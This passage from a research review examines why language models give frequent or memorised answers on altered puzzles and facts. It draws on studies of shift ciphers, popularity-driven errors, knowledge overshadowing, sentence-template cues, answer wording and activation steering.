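The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theory needed to explain whether evidence in the prompt can overcome a frequent pattern, but the theorem defines the shortcut as the more frequent path and assumes that the prompt doesn't change which path is more probable. The more frequent path then remains more probable whatever the prompt contains.

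Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption won't always hold. They think it fits cases in which the two keys rarely appeared together in pretraining, so the model never learned how one affects the other. If the keys often appeared together, the model may have learned which one matters and may answer correctly. They did not measure how often the keys in their questions appeared together, so they can't say which questions belong to which group.

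The assumption fails for the car wash question, their own example of key-selection bias. In the distance sweep by Li and colleagues, the need to bring the car multiplied the odds of driving by an average of between 7 and about 24,000, depending on the model. Most of the models favoured walking so strongly to begin with that they still chose it at short distances. These results fit much better with an account in which the model weighs a prior against the evidence than with one in which the prior alone determines the answer.

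In an appendix, Hu and colleagues do let the prompt matter, supposing that it can multiply the prior of each path by any factor between 1/B and B. At most, the prompt multiplies the correct path's prior by B and divides the shortcut's by B, which changes the odds by a factor of B². The shortcut is therefore sure to stay ahead if its prior odds exceed B². With the invented prior odds of 1,000 to 1, this happens whenever B is below about 32. This version is much more plausible, but we can't use it to predict which questions a model will get wrong, because the researchers don't estimate B for any model.

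The proof of the main theorem has another problem, which especially affects task-retrieval bias. Suppose the shortcut key comes with its task half the time, the correct key comes with its task one time in twenty, and neither key ever comes with the other's task. The theorem counts this as a tenfold advantage for the shortcut. But the theorem's second assumption leaves only the two candidate tasks, so each key is certain to lead to its own task and the shortcut has no advantage. The proof drops the term that would have cancelled the advantage, on the grounds that the term is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt.

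Tong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later put the wording back into the formula. In their version, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one are proportional to

[π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)]

where x is the question and k_r and k_w are the keys that lead to the right and wrong answers. This is the prior multiplied by the weight of the wording. The formula still assumes that the model weighs words according to how often they appeared with each key in pretraining, which post-training could change.

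In their example, the model must decide whether a musician linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to an act called the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Only Stewart fits, but the model chose Clapton. The record label fits both men, so it should not affect the choice, but the researchers suspect that the training text links it more closely to Clapton. If so, mentioning the label favors the wrong answer, and the clue about the All-Stars has to outweigh both that association and the prior.

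The researchers blanked out one keyword at a time in the scientist questions and measured how far the model's preference between the two names moved. It moved by an average of 0.45 log units per token on questions the model had got wrong and 0.50 on those it had got right, so strong associations were just as common behind correct answers. The errors differed more in how the keywords combined, with two keywords pulling in opposite directions in 19.3% of pairs when the answer was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. This supports the idea of competing evidence, but the difference is small.

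### One wrong wording against several right ones

A wrong answer can also win when the right answer has a higher total probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong answer has a probability of 0.35 and the right answer has four possible wordings with a probability of 0.15 each. The right answer totals 0.60, but greedy decoding picks the wrong one because it is more probable than any single wording of the right answer.

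If each wording is a single token, sampling at T = 1 gives the right answer 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which people often do to make a model more reliable, reduces that to about 42%, because a lower temperature favours the most probable token.

The idea comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which studied how GPT-2 and GPT-3 answer multiple-choice questions. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't among the options, leaving little for the listed answer. In another, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the researchers wrote the right answer as "U.S. of A."

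To correct for this, the researchers divided each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises an option's probability and cancels the advantage of common phrases. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easy part of ARC, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%, so correcting for common phrases can also discard useful information.

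According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all the unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 and everything else has 0.1, giving all of that 0.1 to the second option would raise it only to 0.45.

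This kind of competition probably doesn't explain the car wash errors in tests that compare only the words "walk" and "drive", or the scientist errors, since the prompt lists both names. It could matter more for riddles that the model answers in its own words. The stock solution to a famous riddle tends to appear in nearly the same words, while a plain answer to an altered version can start in many ways. But greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so wordings that start with the same token don't compete at that step. None of these studies measured the effect on altered problems.

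### What "frequent" can mean

Explanations based on frequency often mix up three different claims:

- **A common answer string:** The words of the answer are common in general, whatever the question. "Canada" is a more common string than "U.S. of A."
- **A common pairing:** The answer often appears with something in the question, as Einstein does with special relativity.
- **A common form of question:** Questions of this type usually have a certain kind of answer, even if the particular answer is new. A prompt that looks like a riddle usually has a trick solution.

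Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give a formula that separates the first two:

log P(o | s) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s′)

Here o is a string in the output, s is the prompt and s′ is any part of the prompt, including words that aren't next to each other. The first term on the right measures how common o is overall. Each Ψ is the logarithm of how many times more probable o becomes when the prompt contains s′. A wrong answer wins if its total is higher than the right answer's.

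In one of their examples, the open-weight model Olmo-7B had to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model wrote Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* gave the model no reason to choose Elton John, but it made that answer more likely, presumably because he wrote songs for the film.

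The formula holds only if the parts of the prompt are independent, but some of them overlap. Adding the separate effects of "New York" and "born in New York", for example, counts some of the same evidence twice. Sun and colleagues offer the formula as an intuitive guide, and it is more useful for telling the two kinds of frequency apart than for predicting exact probabilities.

The scientist questions can be used to test a version of the first claim, that models simply prefer famous names. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of the person's Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have led to more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, for example, was wrong 17.4% of the time in those cases and 34.2% in the others.

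The researchers conclude that the errors come from particular pairings, such as a scientist's link to a university or an award. That is plausible, but models may also know more about famous scientists, which would make those scientists easier to rule out and could hide a real preference for famous names.

Claude Sonnet 4's "two fathers" answer to the altered surgeon riddle fits the third claim best. A good test of that claim would use newly invented questions that are written like riddles but have plain answers. If models still gave trick solutions, a common string or a common pairing would be an unlikely cause. Counting how often "mother" follows the surgeon riddle in the training text would test only the second claim. Testing the third claim in the training text would mean counting how often questions written like riddles have a trick answer of any kind.

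## What shows that frequency in the training data is involved?

The developers of most commercial models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count how often the surgeon riddle or the Monty Hall problem appears in it. Researchers have instead estimated frequencies from public text, counted facts in the training data of fully open models, and trained models on data they built themselves. The results are strong evidence that frequency affects models' answers. It is less clear how many errors on altered problems are due to frequency, because none of these experiments varied how often a famous puzzle appeared in training.

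### A cipher that should be equally easy at every setting

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves when a model does something else. The researchers predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is probable text and when the task is common, and they expected a smaller and less consistent benefit from probable input. None of these factors should affect a model that correctly applies the fixed rules of a task such as reversing a list.

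The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks. The tasks were decoding or encoding two kinds of cipher, translating to and from Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping articles with the words before them, counting, forming acronyms, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function, and recalling public figures' birthdays.

The clearest results come from the shift cipher, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The reader decodes it by moving each letter back 13 places. F is the sixth letter, and 6 − 13 + 26 = 19, so F stands for S, the nineteenth letter. With a shift of 12, the same message becomes "Efmk tqdq!". E is the fifth letter, and 5 − 12 + 26 = 19, which gives S again. Anyone who can decode the first message this way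 can also decode the second.

GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% at every other shift. Those three are the most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text, where a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

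The peak at 13 could have other causes. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or back gives the same result, and a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. Small shifts may also be easier to work out. But neither reason explains why GPT-4 could handle a shift of 3 and not a shift of 2, whereas frequency does. Claude 3's accuracy also peaked at 13, but it did well on some rare shifts too, so it had probably learned something closer to a general method.

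### Probable answers and "corrected" answers

With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an improbable one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers made the improbable sentences by replacing some of the words in probable ones and then shuffling the result. Each condition had 100 messages, so chance can't account for the gap of 38 percentage points. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones.

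When models decode a message wrongly, they sometimes produce more common text in its place. In one test, researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence, so that people's names were "chanted" rather than "changed" for security reasons. GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the one in the message. When a model can extract very little from the input, its answer depends mostly on which text is common. For example, at a shift of 10, where GPT-4 could hardly decode anything, it once answered "To be or not to be". Models make a similar error on altered riddles, giving the answer to the familiar version.

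These results concern how probable a sentence is, which isn't quite the same as how often it appears in the training data. The researchers estimated probability with GPT-2, an older language model, and a sentence can be probable even if no one has written it before. The probable sentences also came from a news website, so the tested models may have seen some of them in training, while the altered ones were new. Memorising the originals would give a model an advantage, though that would also be an effect of training data.

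Input probability mattered much less, as predicted, except in the birthday task. A model can't reliably give a person's birthday unless the birthday appeared in its training data.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

Comparing two versions of a task gets closer to frequency itself. McCoy and colleagues used these pairs:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 |
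| Pig Latin | Words end in "-ay" | Words end in "-uv" |
| Acronyms | First letter of each word | Second letter of each word |
| Linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 |
| Sorting | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |

Models generally did better on the common version of a task, although some did so poorly on a task that their scores on the two versions could hardly differ. For instance, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order in web text, and all five models did better with alphabetical order.

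Some pairs isolate the effect of frequency better than others. Using reverse order or picking out second letters might be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency. The two linear functions need almost the same arithmetic, but the common one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Web pages often give temperatures in both units, so a model may have memorized many of the answers and not need to calculate them.

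Pig Latin provides a better comparison because it has several versions in use that differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another public collection of text, the researchers found 68 descriptions of the version that adds "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". They added a fifth version, "-say", which never appeared. Models tended to translate into Pig Latin more accurately with the more common endings, and the differences between versions were statistically significant for four of the five models. GPT-4 scored 42% on the most common version and 23% on a rare one. Nothing other than frequency seems likely to make one of these endings so much harder than another. Only two models showed a significant difference when translating back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar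 ending is easier than producing one.

Results were similar when models counted the words in a list. They were often most accurate when the number of words was a multiple of 10, and people write round numbers more often than others. For GPT-4, accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70), even though longer lists are harder to count.

All of these models answered directly, without special prompting. When GPT-4 worked through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose, but the same patterns remained. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. They didn't test people on the same tasks, and people also do better with familiar material.

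### Do reasoning models still show the effect?

These patterns persisted in o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason and released as a preview in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on some of the same tasks and found that it did much better than the earlier models. On the shift cipher, reasoning raised accuracy for both the least and the most probable answers, but a 45-point gap remained between them (47% versus 92%).

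The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of the tasks, including 100% and 99.9% on the two kinds of acronym. Near-perfect scores leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with the letter "i", and decode less probable sentences at shifts of 12 and 13. o1 then scored higher on the common version of both.

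The number of tokens o1 generates before answering is a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI reports this number but hides the tokens' content. The model used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although its accuracy on the two versions was nearly equal. On the other three pairs, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions. Extra reasoning can evidently make up for a task's rarity when the task is easy enough.

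Tests of later reasoning models suggest that a preference for probable text can affect the reasoning itself. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests in which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 decoded random strings of letters. Both models often doubted their decoding because the result was not sensible English. Such doubt is usually reasonable, but here it counted against the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless got the right answer after a very long chain of reasoning, while QwQ-32B often ran out of tokens before settling on one. In an encoding example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out correct steps but gave a wrong final answer.

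These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a short program, which decodes every shift equally well.

### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

The cipher results concern tasks, but many everyday questions ask for facts. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined what models answer when they get a fact wrong. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They estimated how popular a person or place is by counting the language editions of Wikipedia that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer.

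Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were more popular than the right ones, depending on the type of question. For the other five models, the range was 44% to 79%. The researchers conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular, and that models are often more confident in a wrong answer when it is more popular than the right one.

That conclusion is too strong for two of the three types of question. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from names about as popular as the correct ones, about half of them would be more popular than the right answer, or slightly fewer if there were ties. On films and songs, the five other models ranged from 44% to 64%, which is not far from that. The median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answers varies just as much:

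| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of the right answer it missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the wrong answer it gave | 5 | 39 | 186 |

For films, ChatGPT's typical wrong answer was much less famous than the right one. This may be partly because the researchers gave a popularity of zero to names they couldn't find.

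The birthplace questions do support the explanation, since between 69% and 79% of the other models' wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. But a large city is a good guess when a model hasn't learned where a player was born, because more people are born there. So the wrong answers may be sensible guesses, rather than popular answers overriding correct ones the models had learned. Ni and colleagues didn't check whether the models could give the right answer when asked in another way.

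Their counts of shared articles also help test whether a common pairing explains the errors, as when a model names a film's producer instead of its director. For the five other models, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did in only 5% to 16% of errors on films and songs, and in 33% to 47% of errors on birthplaces. If Wikipedia is a good guide to the training data, most of the wrong directors and performers did not appear with the film or song more often in that data than the right ones did.

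### Counting in the training data itself

Wikipedia only approximates a model's training data. Fully open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoid this problem because their training data is public. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for some 10,000 names and terms. They counted how often both parts of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, appeared in the same stretch of text.

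The researchers compared these counts with how the model represents facts internally. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, a simple formula converts the numbers for the subject into the numbers for the answer. The same formula might convert the numbers for Miles Davis into those for "trumpet" and the numbers for Cat Stevens into those for "guitar". To test whether the model works this way, they used the formula to change the numbers for Miles Davis and checked whether the model then answered "guitar".

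The success rate for a relation correlated strongly with how often its subjects and answers appeared together (r = 0.82). It correlated less strongly with how often the subjects (r = 0.66) or the answers (r = 0.59) appeared on their own, which suggests that the frequency of the pairing matters more than the frequency of either part. The success rate also correlated with the model's accuracy on the facts (r = 0.74).

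The researchers also had copies of OLMo saved at eight points during training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the formula worked almost perfectly once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. The 1-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000 appearances, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, needed about 2,000. Because very common relations reached this threshold early, the amount of training alone can't explain the pattern.

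But a model can answer correctly even when a fact is rare in its training data. After seeing five examples of the task, OLMo correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. The simple formula worked for only 44% of those facts, so the model must often have reached the answer in some other way.

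The study links frequency to how well a model stores correct facts, but it doesn't test whether a frequent answer displaces a correct one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer with a small probe in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They asked OLMo-7B who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it mentioned Albert Einstein. In the training data, they counted 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negated ones. The ratio is only about 1.6 to 1, and they report just five such prompts, so the probe illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

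### Why correlation is not enough

Popular facts differ from obscure ones in more than frequency. They appear in more varied wording and in more reliable sources, and the names in them are often shorter or easier to recognise. Any of these differences could help a model learn them. Even an exact count of how often a subject and answer appear together would not fully predict accuracy. Ni and colleagues compared questions whose subject and answer appeared together in a similar number of articles, and found that models were more accurate when those articles made up a larger part of the subject's overall popularity. For example, a film's director is presumably easier to learn when the film is known for little else.

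Counting in open data leaves these other differences in place. To remove them, researchers can make up the facts, decide how often each appears, and train a model on them.

### Changing the data and watching the errors

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact suppresses a less common one that shares most of its wording. In one of their tasks, a model learns about several made-up events in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The questions about these events all begin with the same words. If the model answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one, even though the training data contains the right answer.

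The researchers varied three quantities:

- **Relative popularity, P:** the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. With five Dubai events and one Istanbul event, P is 5.
- **Relative length, L:** the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7.
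- **Model size, S:** the number of parameters.

The relative hallucination rate, R, measures errors by dividing the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. If a model answers "Dubai" 45% of the time for the Istanbul event and 90% of the time for the Dubai events, R is 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%.

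In models trained from scratch on random strings of tokens, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity when the other two stayed fixed:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set how steeply errors rise, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which each line reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, multiplying P by ten adds the same amount to R each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 20% when P is 2 and 45% when P is 20. The law then predicts 70% at 200, 95% at 2,000 and 120% at 20,000. A value above 100% would mean that the model gave the common answer more often where it was wrong than where it was right, so the line must flatten out somewhere. The experiments stopped at a ratio of 100 to 1, and a famous riddle may well outnumber any altered version by far more than that.

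The researchers then trained existing models further on made-up facts in ordinary English. They used the lines from the random strings to predict how often these models would go wrong, and on average the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. If the true rate was 50%, for example, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%.

Each group in the English tasks had one rare statement and between 2 and 100 common ones. As P increased, there was still one rare statement, and only the number of common statements competing with it grew. This is much stronger evidence of competition than a correlation between popularity and accuracy, which could arise simply because models learn rare facts poorly.

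The Istanbul event requires the model to recall an arbitrary fact, whereas an altered problem puts the deciding fact in the prompt. Some of the other tasks are more like altered problems. In most examples of one logic task, event A came before B and B before C, so A was earliest. In the rare version, A came after B and B after C, so C was earliest. Another task asks for a proverb that begins "Actions speak louder than" and ends in "thoughts" instead of the usual "words". In both tasks, the prompt determines the right answer, but models still gave the common one.

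The length result suggests why a small edit inside a long, familiar text is easy to miss. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a dead cat is put in Schrödinger's box. GPT-4o gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive when the prompt was short, but 50% when the prompt included a longer description of the box. This is a single example, and L can't be the whole explanation. Models also got Goodside's surgeon riddle wrong, where L is low because the altered fact takes up much of the first sentence.

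The finding that larger models make more of these errors is also tentative, because the models came from several families and differed in more than size. They also trained on only about 2 to 20 million tokens of text (the published figures differ), whereas commercial models train on trillions. The finding is consistent with the poor scores of some large models on altered riddles, but not with results on the sibling problem, where larger models generally did better.

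*Truth as a Compression Artifact* (2026) reports that when a false but internally consistent system made up 60% of the training data, models preferred it to the true one in 72% of paired comparisons. Consistency probably matters because a model can learn a false rule as easily as a true one, while scattered errors don't form a rule. That three-to-two majority is far smaller than the ratios in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so a false pattern doesn't have to be overwhelmingly common for models to prefer it.

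### Answers or procedures?

The strongest evidence against a simple frequency account comes from a 2024 study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Ruis and colleagues estimated which documents in a sample of the pretraining data had most influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics questions, they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code, and usually didn't contain the answer itself. The same documents were often influential for many questions of one type.

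If the models had been repeating stored solutions, documents containing the answer should have ranked highly for the mathematics questions too. But the study doesn't rule out an effect of frequency, because a procedure can also be common or rare. The cipher results fit well with such an effect. Few of the test messages can have appeared in the training data in encoded form, so GPT-4's advantage at a shift of 13 must come mainly from having seen that shift applied to other messages.

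A more recent experiment supports this. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a model works out general instructions for a task, which are then added to the prompt. On the shift cipher, this method helped more at uncommon shifts than at common ones, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter passes the end of the alphabet. Explicit instructions can apparently make up for some of a model's limited training on a task. The gains weren't uniform, however, and GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10.

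Ruis and colleagues used ordinary questions rather than altered versions of famous ones, and their method estimates influence rather than measuring it directly. Famous puzzles may be different because their answers and solution methods both appear many times in the training data. When a model wrongly recommends switching doors in an altered Monty Hall problem, it may be repeating the well-known advice or applying the well-known calculation where it doesn't fit. Training data full of the original problem could cause either error. To tell them apart, researchers could train one model on texts that give only the advice and another on texts that work through the calculation, then compare their answers to the altered problem.

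## What inside the model lets wording and recall override reasoning?

A model that sees a famous puzzle many times in training could learn the puzzle's answer, the method for solving it, or only what such questions look like. To find out which it uses, researchers change the form of a sentence while keeping its content, or alter the model's internal calculations while it runs. Nearly all of this work tests open models, most of them small, on tasks simpler than a riddle.

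### Sentence form as a cue

Every sentence has a grammatical template, the order in which its parts of speech appear. If a template appears in the training text mainly with one topic, a model may learn to treat the template as a sign of that topic and rely less on the words. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this with training data in which template and topic always went together.

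The researchers collected facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence template. The templates were deliberately vague. For example, the one for countries links a place to its country with the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then further trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 of these examples.

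In the test, the models had to supply the missing half of each fact while the wording varied. Some prompts kept the template but filled it with synonyms, opposites or random words. The researchers illustrate this with "Where is Paris located?", which becomes "Where is Paris undefined?" with opposites and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with random words. Other prompts paraphrased the fact in a new template. The researchers also moved facts into the templates of other subjects, so a fact about a country might take the form the model had learned for genres.

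| Wording of the prompt | 1B model, usual subject | 1B model, other subject | 13B model, usual subject | 13B model, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

The models did almost as well when words in the training wording were replaced with their opposites, even though this changed the meaning of the sentence. They lost more than half their accuracy when the same kind of fact appeared in another subject's template. Shaib and colleagues open with an example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in their experiment the models usually failed when given random words like these.

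Because the sentences were vague, only the template and the name in the prompt indicated which kind of fact to supply, so relying on the template was a sensible way to learn the task. The experiment is good evidence that models can tie an answer to a sentence form, but weaker evidence that they would do so when the wording is clear.

A second experiment used instruction data that existing models may have seen in training. It counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. With templates reworded using synonyms, OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But a model would probably do worse on close rewordings of templates it had already failed on, whatever the cause of the failure.

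Even on the familiar templates, OLMo-2-7B scored only 46% with opposites and 15% with random words, so it depended on the words much more than the specially trained models did. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm what data the model was trained on. They also did not test reasoning models. Sentence form could plausibly explain why a prompt written like a riddle gets a riddle-like answer, but these experiments did not include riddles.

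### Answers that match the training text

The wording of an answer matters as well as the wording of the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* presents ParaEval, a method that gives each option in a multiple-choice question up to six wordings and scores the option by the most probable one. The score is a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that exact wording.

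In one question about ecological relationships, the correct option was "parasite-host". A 1-billion-parameter model gave it a log-likelihood of −4.2 and gave "mutualism" −3.6, which made "mutualism" about 1.8 times as probable, so the model answered incorrectly. Rewording the correct option as "parasitism" raised its log-likelihood to −0.5. It was then about 40 times as probable as "parasite-host" had been and 22 times as probable as "mutualism", so the model answered correctly.

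Rewording can also remove the correct answer's advantage. In another question, the correct option "They slow down" was about 13 times as probable as "They speed up". When the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the wrong one was only slightly ahead, by 0.1. Across ARC's easy part, ParaEval turned 102 of this model's wrong answers right and 149 of its right answers wrong.

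To test whether the training text causes these preferences, the researchers trained one English model on a set of documents and another on the same documents after translating them into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the content. Under standard scoring, the model trained on the original text led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, its lead on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and it fell 1.3 points behind on HellaSwag.

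The effect on a single phrase can be large. On one question, the model trained on the original text gave the correct answer, "getting a vaccination", a log-likelihood of −7.6, while the other model gave it −16.2. But for the single word "vaccination", the other model's log-likelihood was higher, at −1.6 against −4.5. It could evidently connect the question with vaccination, but it gave very little probability to the benchmark's phrase.

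Most of these models are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but open models with up to 120 billion were also sensitive to how the options were worded. Surface form competition also affects these scores. In a related comparison, an English and a Spanish model differed by about two points under likelihood scoring, but by only 0.1 points when they wrote their own answers. The effect is therefore probably weaker in a chat, where the model chooses its own words.

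### Changing a model's calculations while it runs

Prompt experiments can't reveal whether a model that gives a frequent answer also worked out the right one. For that, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. A model has many layers, and at each layer it keeps a long list of these numbers for every token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform the information at each token separately. Each layer adds both results to the existing list:

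new activations = old activations + attention output + feed-forward output

Activation patching tests which of these numbers affect an answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt that it answers correctly and on a corrupted prompt that it gets wrong. They repeat the corrupted run, but replace one set of activations with the matching set from the clean run. In an example from *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the corrupted run gives "Rome" instead of "Paris". If the replacement brings back "Paris", the activations from the clean run carried information that can change the answer.

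Steering is a less precise method, in which researchers find a direction, a fixed list of numbers representing some difference between prompts, and add a multiple of it to the model's activations as it runs. If the answers change as predicted, the direction has some causal effect, though it may represent something other than what the researchers intended.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

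In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used steering to shift models between remembering and reasoning. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. Their questions ranged from recalling a capital city to solving grade-school mathematics. For MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed.

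The researchers averaged a model's activations at the last token of each question, separately for the two kinds of question, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average for reasoning questions − average for recall questions

They steered the model by replacing its activations h with h + αr. A positive α moves the model toward reasoning, and a negative α moves it toward recall.

On the MMLU-Pro questions that needed reasoning, a positive α raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points. A negative α helped with recall, raising Gemma's accuracy on the other MMLU-Pro questions from 37.5% to 50.1%.

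The most relevant test used GSM-Symbolic, which varies the details of GSM8K problems. Moving the models toward recall lowered their accuracy more on the varied problems than on the originals, where a very small move slightly improved accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and solved it partly from memory. This fits the idea that recall works for familiar problems and fails for altered ones, although GSM-Symbolic makes only mild changes.

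It's less certain that the direction separates reasoning from recall. It sorted questions in both English and Chinese, so it doesn't depend on one language's vocabulary. But the reasoning questions were mostly about mathematics and science, while many of the recall questions were about people, places and the humanities, so the direction may partly reflect subject matter.

More reasoning isn't always better, either. One question gives the speed of a sound wave in air as v and asks for the speed of a wave with four times the frequency. Llama 3 8B reasoned its way to v/4, but steering it toward recall produced the correct answer, v. The researchers chose the sign of α according to whether a test called for recall or reasoning. That choice is hard with an altered problem, because the prompt looks like one the model could answer from memory.

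If recall and reasoning used separate parts of the network, researchers could in principle disable one and keep the other. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report that disabling the parts linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and disabling those linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14%, with hardly any change in the other ability in each case.

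The paper used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points would be four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experimental details cover only one 7-billion-parameter model. The paper says that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning, yet two of the three layers it lists as specialised for reasoning are near the start.

### A correct sum beneath a memorised answer

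Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that a model can compute the right answer and then give a memorised wrong one. They trained very small models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions. In 5% of these, every digit of the answer was wrong. For example, 3012 + 2473 might appear as 7143 instead of 5485.

At first, the models learned to add. They gave the true sums even for the corrupted examples, although the training data never included those sums. Later, they memorised the wrong answers, and by the end of training they reproduced nearly all of them while still solving new additions almost perfectly.

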